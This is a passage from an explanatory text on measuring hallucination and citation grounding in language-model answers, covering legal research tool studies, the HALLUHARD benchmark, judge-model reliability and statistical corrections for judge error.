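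A graded score avoids choosing a class. Yotkova and colleagues turn the reference answer g and the model's answer p into full statements, and a small language model estimates whether each statement follows from the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. The score is

CAP = 0.85 × D(g → p) + 0.15 × D(p → g),

where D is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability that the first leaves it open. If the small model were certain of every relation, the scores would be:

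| Answer | Does it follow from the reference? | Does the reference follow from it? | CAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equivalent | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| partial | yes | left open | 0.90 |
| overinclusive-valid | left open | yes | 0.41 |
| alternative-correct | left open | left open | 0.30 |
| contradictory | contradicted | contradicted | 0.00 |

The formula thus gives an incomplete answer more than twice the score of a complete one with a true addition. In the experiments, CAP ranked the better answer higher in 77.7% of all pairs of answers from different ranks, compared with 61.1% for the best existing metric. But when the pair was an overinclusive-valid answer and a partial one, CAP ranked them correctly only 16.3% of the time.

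A single number also doesn't show why an answer scored low. An answer might score 0.4 because it adds a true detail or because the small model gives a low-confidence judgment of a false one, and these cases should be handled differently. For finding faults, it is probably more useful to apply the four categories to individual claims and report refusals and completeness separately.

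## How reliably people and automated judges assign the categories

Labelling mistakes, like errors in answer keys, can outnumber the answers that truly belong in a small category. The labels come either from people or from a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers. A study of legal research tools illustrates how much work careful hand-labelling takes and how much it can still leave out.

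### Legal research tools scored by hand

*Hallucination-Free?* tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research (on the Westlaw platform) and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal texts and answer from them. GPT-4 answered the same questions without documents.

The researchers preregistered the questions, publishing them before the test, so they couldn't later choose the ones the tools answered wrongly. Some came from bar exams, and others concerned recent changes in the law or points on which American appeals courts disagree. A few had false premises, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels.

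Labellers first decided whether each answer was correct, meaning relevant and free of false statements, even immaterial ones. If it was, they checked its citations and chose one of three labels:

- "Grounded" means that the key claims cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question.
- "Misgrounded" means that a key claim cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply.
- "Ungrounded" means that a key claim has no citation.

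Answers counted as accurate if they were correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if they were incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
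| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, so each complete answer was about twice as likely to mislead a lawyer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Since a single false statement made an answer incorrect, length probably explains part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate.

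The researchers chose hard questions on purpose, and the companies have changed their tools since, so these rates don't show how often a lawyer would get a wrong answer today.

### What the legal labels leave out

The study's labels don't match the four categories exactly. The next table gives some of the researchers' examples with labels from both sets, with the cited source treated as the evidence.

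| Answer | Label in the study | Outcome in the study | Four-way category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing the case that established this | correct, grounded | accurate | justified-true |
| The same answer, citing a case about police questioning | correct, misgrounded | hallucinated | unjustified-true |
| The same answer without a citation | correct, ungrounded | incomplete | unjustified-true |
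| There is no right to same-sex marriage | incorrect | hallucinated | justified-false or unjustified-false |

The study improves on the four-way scheme by separating the second row from the third, since a wrong citation is worse than none.

In the last row, however, the published labels don't separate justified-false answers from unjustified-false ones, because the labellers didn't check the grounding of incorrect answers. Two of the tools' errors illustrate the difference. Lexis+ AI, in a trial run, and Ask Practical Law AI were both asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, and both answered as if it were still in force, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. Lexis+ AI relied on a real case that describes the old standard, so its answer may well be justified-false if the retrieved text gave no sign that the standard was obsolete. Ask Practical Law AI's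 answer is unjustified-false, because it cited three articles that all discuss the reversal and so contradict it.

The researchers found reasoning errors, such as mistaking a defendant's argument for the court's decision, in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 49% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. If a reasoning error always means that the text didn't support the answer, at most 39%, 51% and 72% could be justified-false. The real shares are probably much lower, since some of the remaining answers were true but misgrounded.

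The study also requires a "grounded" answer to rest on law that applies to the question. An answer that faithfully repeats a retrieved case from the wrong state is therefore misgrounded, even though the supplied information supports it. This is sensible for a product test, because a lawyer needs the law that governs the question. But the label then measures the search program and the model together, and labellers need to know the current law to apply it, so checking support partly involves checking truth.

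### How far the labellers agreed

Three people shared the initial labelling. A fourth then labelled a sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions, without seeing the earlier labels. The instructions included some fine distinctions. For example, when a question had a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal.

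The fourth labeller chose the same outcome as the first three for 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.77, which implies that p_e was about 37%. A kappa of 0.77 means the labellers achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over chance, which is good for such technical material.

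The sample is small, though, so agreement on 41 of 48 answers is compatible with a long-run rate from about 73% to 93%. The kappa covers only the final outcome (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated). If one labeller thought an answer was false and another thought it was true but misgrounded, both would record "hallucinated" and count as agreeing. The study gives no separate agreement figures for correctness and groundedness, the two labels the four-way scheme needs.

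High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on a rare category. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 answers as justified-false, but only one answer gets that label from both. They agree on whether the label applies for 92 of the 100 answers. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. An evaluator who reports a rare category should therefore report the agreement for that category separately.

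### The dispute over products and definitions

The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI only with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters's how-to guides and articles instead of case law. LawNext, a site that covers legal technology, reported complaints that the comparison was unfair. Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm, asked Westlaw's research tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, a question that Ask Practical Law AI had answered incorrectly. The Westlaw tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.

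Thomson Reuters responded that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, answered that the company had turned down three requests for access to the right tool. The company then granted access to that tool, made by Westlaw, and the version of *Hallucination-Free?* dated June 3, 2024 included the results. The critics were right that the choice of product mattered. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

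LexisNexis objected to the definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had "taken a wider position" on what counts as one, and that the company's own analysis had found far fewer. The company promises "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that the user can click through to a real document. The researchers replied in the published version that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question. Their reply is convincing, because a lawyer needs the cited case to support the claim as well as to exist. Pfeifer had a better point about timing, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, after the test.

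### Checking that a source exists and supports the claim

A benchmark from February 2026 scores these two requirements separately. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and reused some of the legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?*. Each conversation had three rounds, with another model writing the follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge model checked a sample of the claims in four steps:

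1. It extracts a claim together with its citation.
2. It searches the web for the source, and repeats the search up to five times if the evidence is insufficient.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDF files and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

A claim fails if the answer to either part of the last step is no. One failed claim described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it requires SimpleQA's questions to have answers that don't change over time.

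Across the four subjects, the average failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. For programming, the failure rate is the share of responses that misused or invented a package or function.

| Model | Source missing or miscited | Real source, but claim unsupported | Passed both checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
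| GPT-5.2 without web search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models, but it hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 cited a real source that didn't support its claim. A checker who only confirmed that the sources existed would have passed 94% of GPT-5.2's claims with web search, twice as many as a checker who also confirmed that the sources supported the claims. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results, although the judge could.

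On the legal questions, web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These rates are shares of claims, so they can't be compared with those in the study of legal tools, which are shares of whole answers. Both models date from late 2025, and the best current models may do better.

A claim that fails this test may still be true, because the judge compares the claim only with its cited source. The judge rejected one reference only because it gave the page range as 637–644 instead of 637–645.

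Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two people who labelled about 120 claims from 10 research answers.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The judge with the people's consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE, an earlier judge, with the people's consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

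SAFE reads only search-result snippets, so it can reject a claim whose support is deeper in the document. The new judge's mistakes about support were mostly from being too strict or too lenient about inference. One answer attributed advice about guiding students to a book on motivation and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions weren't in the book, while the human raters accepted them as illustrations.

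For the legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those about the source and 86% of those about support. Seeing the judge's verdicts may have made the reviewer more likely to agree. None of these figures is adjusted for chance agreement. Most models' research claims failed far more often than they passed, so a judge that rejected everything might also have agreed with people fairly often.

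### How the prompt and the mix of answers affect a judge

A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on how the evaluator words the task. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the judges in FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a response stays within a given document. The prompt that worked best for two of the three judges asks for a label for each sentence:

- "supported", with a passage from the document that fully supports the sentence
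- "contradictory", with a passage that conflicts with it
- "unsupported", if the document does neither
- a fourth label for sentences that need no support

The prompt also tells the judge not to use outside knowledge unless it is trivial.

Jacovi and colleagues compared each version with human labels for about 400 responses. Roughly 85% of the responses were grounded, so a judge that accepted every response would have been right about 85% of the time while missing every ungrounded one. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole response, it was also right 85% of the time, but it missed 94% of the ungrounded responses. When it labelled each sentence, its accuracy fell to 81%, but it was much more useful because it missed only 32% of the ungrounded responses.

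For this reason, Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which counts the rare label as much as the common one. The F1 score for a label combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right, with recall, the share of the real cases that it finds, by the same formula as VeriScore. A judge that accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.46. The three judges scored between 0.70 and 0.71 with their best prompts, and still made many mistakes.

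| Judge | Ungrounded responses it missed | Grounded responses it rejected | Share of its rejections that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 42% |

More than half of the rejections by Claude and GPT-4o were wrong, even though each accepted more than 80% of the grounded responses. Later judges are probably better than these 2024 models, but if a judge sometimes rejects grounded responses, most of its rejections will be wrong when faults are rare enough.

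The leaderboard averages the scores from the three judges, partly because models tend to favour their own responses, in this case by 3.23% on average. Averaging also evens out differences in strictness. On the public questions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69% with Gemini as the judge, 65% with Claude and 50% with GPT-4o. Averaging can't remove an error that all three judges make, such as accepting a plausible conclusion that isn't in the document.

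Legal answers were similarly difficult for automated judges in 2024. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at Thomson Reuters took answers that legal professionals had verified against their sources and had GPT-4o subtly change them to produce ungrounded versions (*Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, 2024). One original answer explained that a party must preserve documents until the litigation is resolved or the party no longer expects litigation. In the altered version, the duty ended when the party filed a motion to dismiss.

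The best method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims from the answer and the documents, then compare the two lists. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the test set and took 26 seconds per answer. Asking GPT-4o directly scored 0.76 and took about 2 seconds. Methods that only measured how similar the answer was to the documents scored 0.49 or less, no better than guessing, because an altered sentence still shares most of its words with the source. Real unsupported claims may be easier or harder to find than these deliberate changes.

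A judge may also do badly because its only options are "true" and "false", and neither fits well when the passage doesn't mention a claim. In *FaaF*, Katranidis and Barany (2024) added a third option, "Not clear from the given passage", and had a program convert it to "false" afterwards. They reasoned that a judge answers more reliably when it has separate options for missing evidence and contrary evidence. They also gave the judge all the claims at once in a structured form, instead of one by one.

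People labelled 281 facts against passages that were complete, partly wrong or very incomplete. Ordinary true-or-false prompts were unreliable when the passage was wrong or incomplete. The structured method made far fewer errors in identifying unsupported facts and needed less than a fifth as many calls to the judge. The structured form probably contributed to this, along with the third label. An evaluator looking for misprints would do better to keep the third label than to convert it.

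### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose 910 of 1,000 answers are true, and an evaluator wants to know how many of these are unjustified. The documents support 850 of them but not the other 60. A judge model labels 90% of each kind correctly.

| | Judge flags it as unsupported | Judge accepts it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Supported answers | 85 | 765 | 850 |
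| Total | 139 | 771 | 910 |

The judge flags 139 answers as unsupported, more than twice the actual number, and 85 of those flags (61%) are false alarms. This happens because supported answers are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber all the unsupported ones.

The standard correction also works for medical tests, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let u be the real share of unsupported answers and f the share that the judge flags. Let s be the share of unsupported answers that it flags, and t the share of supported answers that it accepts. The flagged answers consist of the unsupported ones it catches and the supported ones it flags by mistake, so

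f = s × u + (1 − t) × (1 − u).

Solving for u gives

u = (f + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

In the example, f is 139/910, or 15.3%, and s and t are both 0.9. The formula gives u = 0.053/0.8, or 6.6%, which matches the true count of 60 answers out of 910. The formula recovers this count but can't identify which 54 of the 139 flagged answers are real cases. If the judge were no better than chance, s + t would equal 1, so the flags would carry no information and the formula would require dividing by zero.

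The result also depends heavily on t, which the evaluator has to estimate from a sample that people have checked. In the next table, the 139 flags and s = 0.9 stay the same, but the estimate of t changes.

| Estimated share of supported answers the judge accepts | Corrected number of unsupported answers |
| --- | --- |
| 86% | 15 |
| 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 92% | 81 |
| 94% | 100 |

Estimating t to within two percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 860 supported answers that people have checked, which is nearly as much work as checking all 910 true answers by hand.

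When unsupported answers are rare, it is usually better to have people read the flagged answers. Here they would read 139 answers and find 54 of the 60 unsupported ones. They could then check a random sample of the accepted answers to estimate the most the judge is likely to have missed. If they checked 100 and found no unsupported ones, the judge probably missed fewer than about 23 among the 771 it accepted.

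The correction can also widen the gap between models' scores. On the public FACTS Grounding questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 86% across the three judges and o1-preview averaged 62%. Correcting each judge's score with its measured error rates gives averages of about 94% and 38%. The raw scores understate the gap because errors in both directions lower high scores and raise low ones. The corrected figures are rough, because they rest on about 60 ungrounded responses and assume that each judge's error rates are the same for every model's responses.

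### When truth and support labels are wrong together

Correcting the two scores separately doesn't give the number of answers in each of the four categories, because those numbers also depend on whether the two labels are wrong on the same answers. Suppose the documents support 40 of the 90 false answers in the example, and the truth label and the support label are each right 90% of the time. The last two columns compare independent errors with errors that always fall on the same answers.

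| Category | Real number | Recorded with independent errors | Recorded when both labels fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| justified-true | 850 | 698 | 770 |
| unjustified-true | 60 | 130 | 58 |
| justified-false | 40 | 114 | 42 |
| unjustified-false | 50 | 58 | 130 |

In both cases the evaluator records 828 answers as true and 812 as supported, and the correction gives the right totals, 910 and 890. But the recorded categories would lead the evaluator to different repairs. If the errors in the two labels are independent, the evaluator would search for misprints behind 114 answers recorded as justified-false, although the true number is only 40. If the errors tend to occur together, the evaluator would blame the model or the search program for 130 answers recorded as unjustified-false, although the true number is only 50.

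To correct all four numbers at once, people have to check both labels on the same sample of answers. The evaluator can then estimate a table M, in which each entry is the chance that an answer from one real category receives a particular recorded label. If c lists the four real shares and r the four recorded ones, then r = Mc, and the correction is

c = M⁻¹r.

Measuring how reliably people and automated judges assign the categories requires enough examples of each one. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about eight justified-false ones, so the evaluator may have to create more by planting errors in documents.

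Joint errors are especially likely when one judge model assigns both labels. It may misread a technical answer and get both labels wrong. It may also base the support label on facts learned in training instead of on the note. For example, if the note misprints the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening year as 1930 and the answer is the correct year, "1932", the judge may mark the answer as supported because it matches the year learned in training. It would then record an unjustified-true answer as justified-true. By the same mistake, it would record the answer "1930" as unjustified-false, although the note supports it. A judge that always made this mistake would never record an unjustified-true or justified-false answer.

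As a precaution, evaluators can use different judges for the two labels and give the judge of support only the document and the answer, not the answer key. That judge can still remember the year, so evaluators should also test it by swapping the two notes about the bridge while keeping the answer the same. The swap should change the support label but not the truth label.
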